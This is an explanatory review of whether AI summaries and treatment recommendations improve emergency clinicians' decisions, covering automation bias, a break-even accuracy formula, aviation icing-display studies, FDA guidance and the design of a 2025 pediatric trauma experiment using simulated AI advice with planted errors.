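# AI decision-support displays in emergency care: do summaries and recommendations improve clinicians' treatment decisions?

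## Emergency decisions, three kinds of display, and how the use of advice is scored

A decision-support display is a screen that presents patient information, predictions or advice to a clinician, who then makes the decision. A simple example is prescribing software that warns doctors about drugs that interact badly. Developers have since built displays that use artificial intelligence (AI) for emergency departments, where clinicians often treat patients before knowing exactly what is wrong with them. Some of these displays only organize the patient's data, while others also recommend a treatment.

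Experiments are needed to determine whether either kind improves treatment decisions, because clinicians may still make mistakes when they use an accurate AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomized trial from outside emergency care. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, scored 76% on written cases. Doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

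### How an emergency team reaches a decision

Information about a badly injured patient reaches the team in pieces. A paramedic gives a spoken handover, a nurse reads out the blood pressure, a doctor listens to the chest and calls out the findings, someone else scans the abdomen with ultrasound, and the laboratory reports the first blood results some minutes later. The team leader has to combine all this and choose treatments, usually before all the information is in, because delay can kill the patient. The choices include life-saving interventions, meaning urgent treatments such as a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or a tube that drains air or blood from around the lung. *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support*, the report of a hospital trial, put the pace at one critical decision every 72 seconds.

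Diagnostic and treatment errors occur in about 10% of acute trauma cases, according to *TraumaFlow*, which describes a computer system for managing severe injuries. The review *Decision support by machine learning systems for acute management* reports that experienced staff at established trauma centres followed protocol only 53% of the time. The two figures do not conflict, because a departure from protocol does not necessarily harm anyone. The review attributes these lapses to time pressure, inexperience, reliance on memory, multitasking and poor coordination, especially in the first minutes after the patient arrives.

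These causes suggest different uses for a display. *Teamwork errors in trauma resuscitation* (2012) sorts trauma teams' errors into failures of communication, vigilance, interpretation and management. A screen that keeps every finding in view could plausibly help when nobody heard a blood pressure reading or noticed the pressure falling. It would help less when a team has all the facts but draws the wrong conclusion. In that case, a recommendation might help. Some hospitals have tried this more directive approach. AHRQ, a US government agency for health research, describes a system at The Alfred Hospital in Melbourne that shows prompts on a large overhead monitor during the first hour of resuscitation. The system uses more than 40 algorithms to generate the prompts from the patient's vital signs and a nurse's entries.

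### One patient on three displays

In an invented example, a car hits a 34-year-old cyclist, who reaches hospital 40 minutes later. The team collects the following raw data during his first eight minutes in the department.

| Minutes after arrival | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | What someone says aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 112 | Paramedic: hit by a car, takes a blood-thinning drug |
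| 4 | 118 | 98 | Doctor: tender abdomen, normal breathing sounds |
| 8 | 132 | 86 | Doctor: ultrasound shows fluid in the abdomen, probably blood |

With *no AI support*, clinicians see and hear only these ordinary data, which are never presented as a table. The monitor shows only the current numbers, so clinicians have to remember the earlier ones to see the trend. A clinician who was busy when the paramedic spoke may not know about the blood thinner.

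*AI information synthesis* means patient data that an AI system has collected, ordered and flagged, without advice on what to do. For the cyclist, one panel might read: male, 34, struck by car, on a blood thinner; heart rate 132, up from 104; systolic pressure 86, down from 112 (shown in red); fluid in abdomen on ultrasound. A trained reader will immediately suspect internal bleeding but must still decide how to treat it.

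An *AI recommendation* is an AI system's explicit statement of which treatment or action to choose. The same screen would now also show "Start blood transfusion. Estimated chance that the patient needs it: 82%."

A synthesis resembles a recommendation in one respect: it also steers clinicians, because somebody has decided what turns red and what to leave out. If the system had left out the blood thinner, the panel would look just as tidy, and the team might not think of giving a drug to reverse its effect. But a clinician can check a wrong blood pressure against the monitor, whereas checking a recommendation means working through the case again, which takes the time the display was meant to save. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* describes the 2025 trauma experiment, which compared no AI support, synthesis alone, and synthesis with a recommendation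 added. The difference between the last two conditions measures the effect of the advice itself.

### Reliance and trust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. An example is a doctor who reads "no bleeding detected" on the screen and does not look at the ultrasound image.

Two kinds of mistake can follow. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the display recommends a chest tube for a patient whose lungs are healthy and the doctor inserts one. An *omission error* is failing to act because the automated system gave no prompt, as when a patient's blood pressure falls for several minutes, no alert appears, and nobody orders blood.

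Automation bias is a mental habit that researchers mostly have to infer from decisions. *Over-reliance* is following advice when it is wrong, as when an AI system recommends sending a patient with a slow internal bleed to an ordinary ward and the doctor agrees. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring advice when it is right, as when the display recommends a transfusion for the cyclist but the team leader waits until the cyclist collapses.

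Over-reliance in this sense does not prove that anyone was careless. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, point to studies in which people accepted wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it, but not taking it in. Following wrong advice can also be a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. The doctor has good reason to believe that the system diagnoses better than the average heart specialist. It puts the chance of one condition at 76%, the patient's history fits, and the doctor treats for it. But the patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. A study would score this as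 over-reliance. Holm and colleagues argue that in most such cases the clinician is not negligent, and it is hard to say what the doctor should have done differently in the time available.

For that reason it is more useful to look at a clinician's pattern over many cases. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how likely the advice is to be right. For example, a doctor acts readily on transfusion advice when all the readings are reliable, but re-examines the patient when the blood-pressure cuff has slipped. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a doctor who distrusts a system may still follow it for lack of time. In Sánchez's description of calibrated behaviour, the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats its output as one item of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. At the opposite extreme, the clinician anchors on the output and defers to it when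 they disagree. This is a conceptual framework, and Sánchez has not measured how many clinicians are near either extreme.

### Scoring decisions against a known answer

Many experiments give clinicians *vignettes*, which are scripted patient cases, and score each decision against a *ground truth*, the answer that counts as correct. Researchers set the ground truth by expert review or by what happened to the patient. Both methods can be disputed, because experts disagree with one another and a patient's record shows the treatment the team gave, which may not be the one the patient needed.

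Once the ground truth is established, the advice and the decision can each be scored as right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The counts below are invented and describe 100 yes-or-no transfusion decisions, made with advice that was right 75 times.

| | Clinician decides correctly | Clinician decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice right** | Accepts good advice: 60 | Under-reliance: 15 |
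| **AI advice wrong** | Rejects bad advice: 10 | Over-reliance: 15 |

The labels don't fit every case. A clinician who agrees with the advice may have decided before seeing it, and so not have relied on it. When there are more than two options, a clinician can also reject a wrong recommendation but choose another wrong treatment, which is a mistake but not over-reliance.

The bottom row of the table is hard to fill. If an AI system is right nine times in ten and each clinician sees ten cases, each clinician will get wrong advice in about one case, and nobody can predict which one. Researchers therefore often use *simulated AI*, advice that they have scripted and presented as an AI system's output, so that they know the error rate. They include *planted errors*, which are pieces of deliberately wrong advice. But an error that is too obvious makes clinicians look more vigilant than they are,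 and a participant who catches one may distrust all the advice that follows.

A study that plants errors in the AI's advice also needs a group that works without AI, to show whether the wrong advice did harm. Suppose clinicians decide correctly in 40% of the cases with wrong advice. The advice did harm if they would have got 60% right unaided, but if they would have got only 40% right, the cases were hard and the advice made no difference. The comparison is fair only if the same cases appear under each condition and the version each clinician sees is chosen at random.

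Lyell and colleagues compared correct and incorrect software alerts with no alerts, though they studied prescribing rather than emergency care. They gave nine scripted cases to 120 students in the last two years of medical school. Every case included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts in some cases, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine in others, and in the rest missed it and flagged a safe one instead. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. Incorrect alerts therefore raised the miss rate by about 29 percentage points, from a baseline at which students already missed about half the errors. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them easy access to a reliable drug reference.

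### The break-even accuracy

A study that plants errors does not directly show how a display would perform in a hospital, because the researchers chose the error rate. A short formula makes the conversion:

aided accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × w

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right, and *w* is their accuracy when the advice is wrong. The formula is a weighted average of the two rows of the table. In the invented example, clinicians were correct in 60 of the 75 cases with right advice, so *c* = 0.80, and in 10 of the 25 cases with wrong advice, so *w* = 0.40. With *a* = 0.75, aided accuracy is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70.

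Let *u* stand for the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The display neither helps nor harms when aided accuracy equals u:

a × c + (1 − a) × w = u

Collecting the terms in a gives a × (c − w) = u − w, and so

break-even AI accuracy = (u − w) / (c − w)

If u = 0.60, the break-even is (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.50. An AI system that is right more than half the time therefore improves these clinicians' decisions, and one that is right 75% of the time raises their correct decisions from 60 in 100 to 70. If unaided clinicians do equally well on the cases with good advice and those with bad advice, good advice adds 15 correct decisions and bad advice removes 5. The 5 lost decisions are for patients whom the team would have treated correctly without the display. The clinicians are still less accurate than the AI system, because they reject good advice in more cases than they decide correctly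 despite bad advice.

If wrong advice does no damage (w = u), the break-even is zero, and any system that is sometimes right will help. If right advice brings no benefit (c = u), the break-even is 1, and even a nearly perfect system does harm as long as its wrong advice misleads some clinicians.

Real data can show both patterns at once. For spotting the dangerous medicine, Lyell and colleagues' students had u = 0.509, c = 0.917 and w = 0.222, which puts the break-even at 0.41. Alerts could therefore miss more than half of the dangerous medicines without leaving the students worse off. For safe medicines, students wrongly withheld the medicine in 7.4% of cases without alerts, 5.3% when the software correctly gave no alert and 64.3% when the software flagged it. That puts the break-even at 0.96, so the software could wrongly flag only about one safe medicine in 25 before it made the students'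 decisions worse overall. This second estimate is fragile because it depends on the difference between 7.4% and 5.3%, which Lyell and colleagues did not find statistically significant. But a high break-even makes sense here. The students made few mistakes with safe medicines on their own, so the software could improve those decisions only slightly but could make them much worse.

Two assumptions are doubtful. The first is that c and w stay constant when the AI's accuracy changes. Clinicians who learn that a system is good will follow it more, and if c rises to 0.90 while w falls to 0.10, the break-even point rises from 0.50 to about 0.63. The second is that wrong advice falls on cases of ordinary difficulty. Real systems may go wrong mostly on unusual patients, whom clinicians also find hard, and then a value of w measured by planting errors in easy cases will be too high.

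Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, although in an emergency they are seldom equally harmful. Giving blood to a patient who does not need it wastes a scarce supply and carries some risk, but withholding it from a patient who is bleeding to death is usually far worse. Suppose unaided clinicians make 40 mistakes in 100 decisions: 10 missed transfusions and 30 unnecessary ones. With the display they make 30 mistakes, of which 20 are missed transfusions and 10 are unnecessary ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but if a missed transfusion does five times the harm of an unnecessary one, total harm rises from 80 units to 110. In this example, the display reduces total harm only if a missed transfusion is less than twice as bad as an unnecessary one. Readers cannot calculate this when a study reports only a single accuracy figure.

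### Odds ratios and confidence intervals

Many experiments report their results as *odds ratios*. The odds of a correct decision are the number of correct decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. If accuracy is 60% without a display and 70% with it, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, without the display and 70/30, or 2.33, with it. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, 2.33 / 1.5 = 1.56. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 favours the display. In this example, the number of correct decisions rises by only 17%, from 60 to 70 per 100, although the odds rise by 56%.

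A *confidence interval* shows how precisely a study has estimated a number. Researchers calculate a 95% interval using a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. With 100 decisions in each group, the interval around 1.56 runs from about 0.87 to 2.79. It includes 1, so the result is compatible with the display having no effect or even doing slight harm. With 1,000 decisions in each group, the interval narrows to between 1.29 and 1.87. These calculations treat every decision as independent. When a few dozen clinicians each make many decisions, the intervals will be too narrow unless analysts allow for the resemblance between one person's decisions. The estimate of w tends to be the least certain because wrong advice is usually rarer than correct advice. If a study contains only 20 decisions with wrong advice and clinicians get 8 of them right, the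 estimate of w is 40%, with an interval from roughly 20% to 60%, which is too wide to tell whether wrong advice did a little harm or a lot.

### Time-critical decisions in US regulation

US law excludes decision-support software from the medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. In guidance revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Such software therefore remains a device under FDA's oversight, but it is not banned. The guidance is non-binding, and the law firm Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift in it (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical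 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a care pathway for back pain, which can escape enforcement if the pain is chronic but not if it is acute pain after trauma. At a town hall in March, FDA officials added that an acute-care setting does not by itself make software a device, but that an alarm for sepsis or stroke is one (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A discussion paper on generative AI devices, which FDA (2026) issued on 18 August, asks for comments and sets no new rule. FDA's stated concern is automation bias, in the form of both commission and omission errors, and it holds that urgency increases the bias because users lack time to consider other information. Holm and colleagues also list time pressure, workload and complexity among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. The evidence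 is less settled. Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor more complex cases changed the students' automation bias, though they did not vary time pressure, and the only source FDA cites for its claim about urgency is a 2004 aerospace conference paper.

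## Earlier experiments with pilots: showing status or giving commands

More than twenty years before the 2025 trauma experiment, aviation researchers compared *status displays*, which report the state of the aircraft, with *command displays*, which prescribe an action. The experiment most similar to the hospital comparison was about aircraft icing, and Sarter and Schroeder (2001) reported it in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter also worked on, gives further details of the design and results.

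### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice disturbs the airflow over an aircraft. If enough builds up, the wing can stall, meaning that it suddenly loses much of its lift. The tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back that keeps the aircraft level, can stall too. The pilot needs to know which one has stalled because the remedies are nearly opposite, and the wrong one makes the stall worse. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, but after a tailplane stall the pilot usually pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps.

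Pilots cannot easily work this out for themselves. Bragg and colleagues sent 6,407 questionnaires to pilots at regional airlines and received 386 replies, so the pilots who answered may not be typical. Of those who replied, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but a pilot cannot always see the tailplane. The replies also showed gaps and misconceptions in what pilots knew about icing.

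The researchers randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and nowhere in four. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. The information was right 70% of the time, and the researchers controlled when it was wrong. They also varied how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

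Sarter and Schroeder found that pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. The rate fell to 18% when the aid was accurate and rose to 89% when it was inaccurate. These percentages combine the two displays. With either display, pilots did better than they did without an aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did more harm when it came from the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

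If we count an approach without a stall as a success, then *u* = 0.70, *c* = 0.82 and *w* = 0.11, and the formula from the previous section gives a break-even accuracy of about 0.83. The aid was right only 70% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives a stall rate of 39%, compared with 30% for pilots who had no aid. Accurate information prevented about 12 stalls per 100 encounters and inaccurate information caused about 59, so the aid had to be right roughly five times for every time it was wrong to avoid increasing the overall stall rate.

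The estimate is rough because the unaided rate comes from nine pilots and the calculation assumes that the encounters with wrong information were otherwise no harder than the rest. Still, the gap is large enough that the harm is difficult to attribute to chance alone.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter attribute part of the pilots' misplaced trust to the fact that operators usually learn only a system's overall reliability, so it would be unfair to call the pilots gullible. A pilot who knows that an aid is right 70% of the time still doesn't know whether to follow it in a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter therefore tested a display that continually updated the system's confidence in its own performance.

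### Four stages of automation

The difference between the two displays fits a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. They divided automation into four stages, which roughly match the steps by which a person takes in a situation and acts on it. The table applies the stages to icing and to an injured patient.

| Stage | Icing | Injured patient |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors detect ice and measure how the aircraft responds | A monitor records the blood pressure |
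| Analysing information | The status display shows ice on the tailplane | A screen identifies probable internal bleeding |
| Choosing an action | The command display gives the response | A screen recommends a transfusion |
| Carrying out the action | The flight controls block a dangerous manoeuvre | A pump delivers a drug without waiting for a clinician |

Systems can also automate a stage to different degrees. At the stage of choosing an action, for instance, one system might list several options for the operator, while another picks one and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it. The stages are partly independent, so a machine can make the diagnosis on its own and a doctor can choose the treatment, or the reverse.

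In this scheme, the status display falls under analyzing information and the command display under choosing an action. Neither display carried out the response. The two hospital displays differ in a similar way, but the comparison is inexact in two respects.

AI information synthesis can leave out the diagnosis, as in the panel for the injured cyclist, where the doctor had to infer the bleeding. The status display in the simulator went further by showing where the ice was. A well-trained pilot who knows that the ice is on the tailplane more or less knows how to respond.

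The command display also replaced the information about the ice, whereas the 2025 trauma experiment added a recommendation to the synthesis. A pilot given a wrong command had no diagnosis on the screen to check it against, while a clinician who sees "start blood transfusion" beside a normal, steady blood pressure has a reason to hesitate. The icing result may therefore overstate the harm from a wrong recommendation shown alongside the patient's data.

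### Eighteen experiments pooled

One experiment with 27 pilots cannot establish a general rule. A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments, including the icing study, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation reached a later stage or did more within a stage.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the analysts used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed, giving tied ranks where the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical).

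| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus went with better routine performance, but also with worse performance after the automation broke down and poorer *situation awareness* (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next). The analysts called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

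The pattern was strongest in the six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action. The average tau in these experiments was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The analysts propose that people who choose their own actions keep track of the situation, which makes them better prepared to take over when the automation stops. If this is right, the step from informing to recommending matters more than other increases in automation.

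The evidence of harm is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Only two of the six experiments reported performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on those two. The analysts also used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, the result for routine performance would still be significant, but the results for breakdowns and situation awareness would not.

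The meta-analysis also fits the medical question poorly, because the analysts defined a breakdown as the automation failing completely, so that people had to do the task by hand. A blank screen warns users that they need to think for themselves, and they get no such warning from a display that recommends the wrong treatment. The analysts counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and they pooled only the icing experiment's results for routine performance. The icing experiment is therefore more direct evidence than the meta-analysis for the claim that a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information.

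Tau also measures only whether one condition tended to beat another, not by how much, so a small but consistent gain could produce the same value as a large one. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, often performing tasks they had only just learned.

Some researchers doubt that the scheme of stages is suited to predicting behaviour in complex work. In a reply to another critic of such models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match observations of real work. They want researchers to move away from constrained, artificial tasks. Their objection seems likely to apply to trauma teams, because several people share the decision and much of their work is talking to each other.

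More recent evidence also complicates the preference for information alone. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had people manage simulated uncrewed vehicles with and without recommendations, and varied how much additional information the system supplied. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. The researchers had expected the additional information to help most when there was no recommendation. People did seem to examine it more closely then, but it improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

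### The prediction for medicine

Taken together, the pilots' results and the pooled experiments predict that a recommendation will help clinicians more than a synthesis when it is right and harm them more when it is wrong. In the notation of the previous section, adding a recommendation should raise *c* and lower *w*. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the AI system's accuracy, *a*. A recommendation improves on a synthesis if

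a × (extra accuracy when right) > (1 − a) × (accuracy lost when wrong)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that clinicians shown a synthesis decide correctly in 75% of cases where the AI system has read the patient correctly and in 55% of cases where it has not. Adding a recommendation changes these figures to 85% and 35%. Because it gains 10 percentage points when the system is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, the recommendation improves decisions overall only if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the system is right 90% of the time, the recommendation raises clinicians' overall accuracy from 73% to 80%. If it is right half the time, their accuracy falls from 65% to 60%. An experiment that includes only correct advice therefore overstates the benefit of recommendations, because it has no cases in which to measure the loss.

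The size of both effects should vary with more than the type of display. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a simulated aid for avoiding collisions at sea, lists four features that influence how much people depend on an aid: whether it only diagnoses or also advises, how reliable it is, how difficult the problem is, and how well users can see what the system is doing and why. Most earlier research on the last three used aids that only diagnosed, so less is known about their influence when an aid gives advice.

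### How a trauma room differs from a cockpit

An icing aid gets its data directly from the aircraft's sensors, but trauma teams speak many of their findings aloud, and a medical system receives these only if someone enters them or a microphone picks them up. A medical display may therefore be wrong because its data are late or incomplete, even if it processes them correctly. Clinicians may notice such errors more easily than pilots notice a wrong ice reading, since someone in the room has usually seen or heard the missing fact.

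The choices also differ. The simulator presented two main problems with nearly opposite remedies, so acting on the wrong one made matters worse almost at once. An injured patient may need several treatments together, and an unnecessary one does not always prevent the team from giving the right one. A surgeon can still operate after an unneeded transfusion. For this reason, wrong advice should do less damage in a trauma room than in the simulator. But a pilot feels the aircraft shake within seconds of a mistake, whereas a patient who needs blood may decline over many minutes, and the team may attribute the decline to the injury.

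The correct answer is also clearer in a simulator, where the researchers decide where the ice is, than in trauma care, where experts may disagree. Clinicians may also be more experienced with the task, because trauma specialists regularly treat injured patients, while many pilots seldom encounter severe icing. Pilots given wrong information did worst when the icing was unfamiliar, which suggests that a faulty recommendation would be more dangerous when the injury is rare or the doctor is junior.

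The two icing papers differ somewhat in their design advice. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues think a command may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong action when a problem, such as a stall, needs an immediate response. They favour a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when there is more time to decide. Trauma care often combines extreme urgency with severe consequences, so this rule doesn't give a single answer for the whole trauma room, but it may work better for individual treatments. Air trapped under pressure around a lung can kill within minutes and a doctor can release it quickly, which favours a direct prompt. A decision to operate on the brain usually allows time for a scan and a second opinion, so a clear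 display of the findings may be safer.

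## The pediatric trauma experiment: how it was built

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested the two kinds of hospital display on two treatments for injured children: blood transfusion and neurosurgery. They chose these treatments because severe blood loss and brain injury are among the most frequent causes of preventable death in pediatric trauma. They hypothesized that AI information synthesis, with or without a recommendation, would improve decisions compared with no AI support. They made no prediction about how the two displays would compare with each other, although the aviation research is mostly about that comparison. The paper appeared as a preprint in May 2025, and the final version, with the same title and abstract, appeared later that year in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery.

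### From a survey to two displays

The design work took place at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms. The researchers emailed a survey to 79 physicians there, asking what information they would consider if an AI system advised them about a transfusion. Of the 19 who replied, 17 wanted the recommended treatment, 15 the probability that the patient would receive it, and 15 the patient data behind the advice. Only three wanted to know how the developers had built the model, and only three how well it performed. This is a little surprising, since it is hard to know how far to trust a system without knowing how often it is right.

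The researchers then interviewed nine emergency physicians for half an hour each. The physicians described how they make these decisions now, sketched their own displays and commented on mock-ups. One mock-up sorted the data into reasons for and against a treatment, but six of the nine preferred versions that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time. Some found a risk level alone hard to use. One physician said of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" The physicians also wanted to be able to overrule the system, and some worried about the legal consequences if the patient's record showed they had.

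Three design rules came out of the interviews: flag abnormal values, show change over time and stay concise. The synthesis display therefore showed the number and severity of abnormalities, used colour to mark changes in vital signs, and listed only the injured body parts relevant to the two treatments. The second display added an estimated risk and a recommendation for each treatment. Drexel University calls the prototype DecAide.

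To stay brief, the displays showed what the team had found but not what it had yet to check. The researchers later suggested that listing the missing items might help a leader decide whether to wait for them. They also tested only one form of synthesis, so a different one might work even if the DecAide panel failed to help. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study from intensive care, built several kinds of display, including one that summarized what clinicians had done for similar patients.

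The people who shaped the displays also tended to work in a different specialty from those who tested them. All nine interviewees and 17 of the 19 survey respondents worked in emergency medicine, while 20 of the 35 participants in the experiment worked in surgery.

### Choosing twelve difficult cases

The researchers wanted cases in which a display could improve the decision, because no display can help if every clinician already sees that a child needs blood. To find them, they searched five years of the hospital's records using two Bayesian networks, models that estimate a probability from whatever findings are available. One predicts transfusion and the other neurosurgery.

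The neurosurgery model uses four facts: the child's level of consciousness, how the pupils react, how the injury happened, and whether the child needed cardiopulmonary resuscitation before reaching hospital. *Development and validation of a Bayesian network predicting neurosurgical intervention after injury* (2023) reports a discrimination of 0.90. This means if we pick one child who had neurosurgery and one who did not, the model gives the first child the higher risk about 90% of the time.

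The researchers sorted the models' risk estimates into low, medium and high. They called a case borderline if its risk for either treatment was medium or within one standard deviation of the medium range. This gave 28 resuscitations. They dropped four because two physicians disagreed about whether the child had needed blood, and chose 12 of the remaining 24. Six of the 12 were borderline for transfusion, and three of those children had needed it. The other six were borderline for neurosurgery, and three of those children had received it.

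The 12 cases in the experiment are far from typical. *Indicators of early transfusion in paediatric trauma* cites a US databank in which about 4% of injured children received blood within 24 hours of admission. A clinician who relied on experience with patients like those would probably say "no" too often in the experiment. A display that helped with the 12 cases would also help less, on average, over an ordinary month, when most decisions are easier.

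A case that is borderline for a model may not be difficult for a clinician, who may hear about injuries that the model ignores. But participants did make more mistakes on the borderline decisions, so the selection worked as intended. It also meant that the risk estimates displayed for these decisions were near the middle of the scale and gave participants little guidance. We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about the value of a confident risk estimate.

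### Expert judgement and the treatment given

The researchers determined the correct answer differently for each treatment. For transfusion, a surgeon and an emergency physician independently read each chart and judged whether the child had needed blood. Records of which children had received blood were not enough, because clinicians often transfuse injured patients who do not need it, and some patients bleed to death before they receive any. For neurosurgery, the correct answer was what the hospital had done.

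Expert review can correct a bad treatment decision. But the reviewers had the patient's chart, which probably contained information that nobody had in the first minutes, so they may have marked a reasonable early decision as wrong. Two experts can also agree and both be mistaken. Dropping the four disputed cases made the remaining answers more reliable, but it also removed some of the most uncertain decisions that trauma teams face.

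Scoring participants against the treatment each child received means that any mistake by the original team counts as the correct answer. A surgeon may have operated on a child who would have recovered anyway, or held back when an operation would have helped. A child who died before reaching the operating theatre would count as not needing surgery. The surgeon probably also had a brain scan, while participants had only the first findings. The risk model counts placing a pressure monitor inside the skull as a neurosurgical intervention. If the experiment used the same definition, a participant who thought a child needed monitoring but no operation could have been marked wrong for answering "no".

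Mistakes in the ground truth matter more than usual here, because the researchers based the recommendations on it. If the reviewers wrongly decided that a child needed blood, the display would normally recommend blood, and a participant who followed the advice would score a point for an unnecessary transfusion. Such errors make the recommendations look more useful than they are. They don't inflate the results for the synthesis in the same way, because it contained only the patient's data. Nobody knows how many such errors there were, but with borderline cases it would be optimistic to assume none.

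### One case as a participant met it

Participants did the experiment online. They answered questions about their background, read the instructions, tried a practice case and then began the 12 vignettes, each a short video with a voiceover.

In an invented example, the participant presses play and a countdown clock starts. A voiceover gives the ambulance crew's report that a nine-year-old fell from a second-floor window and was drowsy at the scene. A monitor in the video shows the vital signs. The voiceover then gives the findings from the hospital examination in the order that trauma teams normally follow, from the airway and breathing to a head-to-toe check. The researchers used speech because team leaders usually stand at the foot of the bed and listen to reports.

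Under the video, the participant marks whether the child needs each of five treatments: a transfusion, neurosurgery, a tube or needle to drain the chest, a breathing tube, and emergency surgery to open the chest. The researchers analysed only the answers about transfusion and neurosurgery. They included the other three treatments because a real team leader has to consider them.

With no AI support, the participant has only the voiceover and the monitor. With AI information synthesis, a panel beside the monitor also fills in each finding as the voiceover mentions it. The third condition uses the same panel and, when the voiceover ends, adds an estimated risk and a recommendation for transfusion and for neurosurgery.

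The voiceovers lasted between 73 and 108 seconds, and participants had another 30 seconds before time ran out. They could answer at any point, change their answers, and move on when ready. This is realistic, but it let participants leave a case before the recommendation appeared, as they did in about a third of the decisions in that condition. The main analysis still counted those decisions under the recommendation condition. This keeps the comparison fair, because excluding them would select slower or less certain participants, but it dilutes any effect the advice had on those who saw it.

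There is a good argument for showing the advice late. In an emergency, an AI system gets most of its information no earlier than the team does, so a recommendation made in the first seconds would be based on very little information. Late advice also lets clinicians form their own view first, which is part of Sánchez's description of calibrated behaviour. But it is a mild test of over-reliance, because a wrong recommendation often had to change an answer the participant had already given, which is harder than influencing someone still undecided. For the same reason, right advice may have helped less than it would have earlier. The researchers did not vary the timing, so their results apply to advice at the end of a case.

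### Right and wrong advice from a simulated AI

Each participant saw 12 recommendations from the simulated AI, two in each of six vignettes. Nine were correct and three were deliberately wrong. The estimated risks came from the real Bayesian models.

The planted errors appeared only where the model's risk estimate was borderline, which made them believable. A recommendation against transfusion would have looked like a malfunction beside an estimated risk of 95%. Drexel University puts the error rate at one decision in eight, counting the same three errors against all 24 of a participant's decisions, half of which came without a recommendation.

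The recommendations were 75% accurate overall, but all the errors were on the harder, borderline decisions. Each participant faced 24 decisions, two for each of 12 cases. Three cases were borderline for both treatments and the other nine for one, which made 15 borderline decisions. The six vignettes with recommendations must have contained between six and nine of these, depending on which cases a participant saw. Three of the recommendations for these decisions were wrong, so the advice was right on only 50% to 67% of them.

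Real systems may well behave like this, so the design is sensible. But simply comparing participants' accuracy with right and wrong recommendations would mix the effect of bad advice with the effect of hard cases. The researchers accounted for this by including borderline status in their statistical model.

The researchers chose 75% accuracy partly because earlier studies had used it and partly as a compromise. Fewer errors would have left too little data on over-reliance, and more might have led participants to distrust the system. Because the experiment tested only one level of accuracy, it can't show how clinicians would treat a system that is right 95% of the time, or how quickly they would abandon one that is right half the time. The first question has become more pressing as medical AI has improved.

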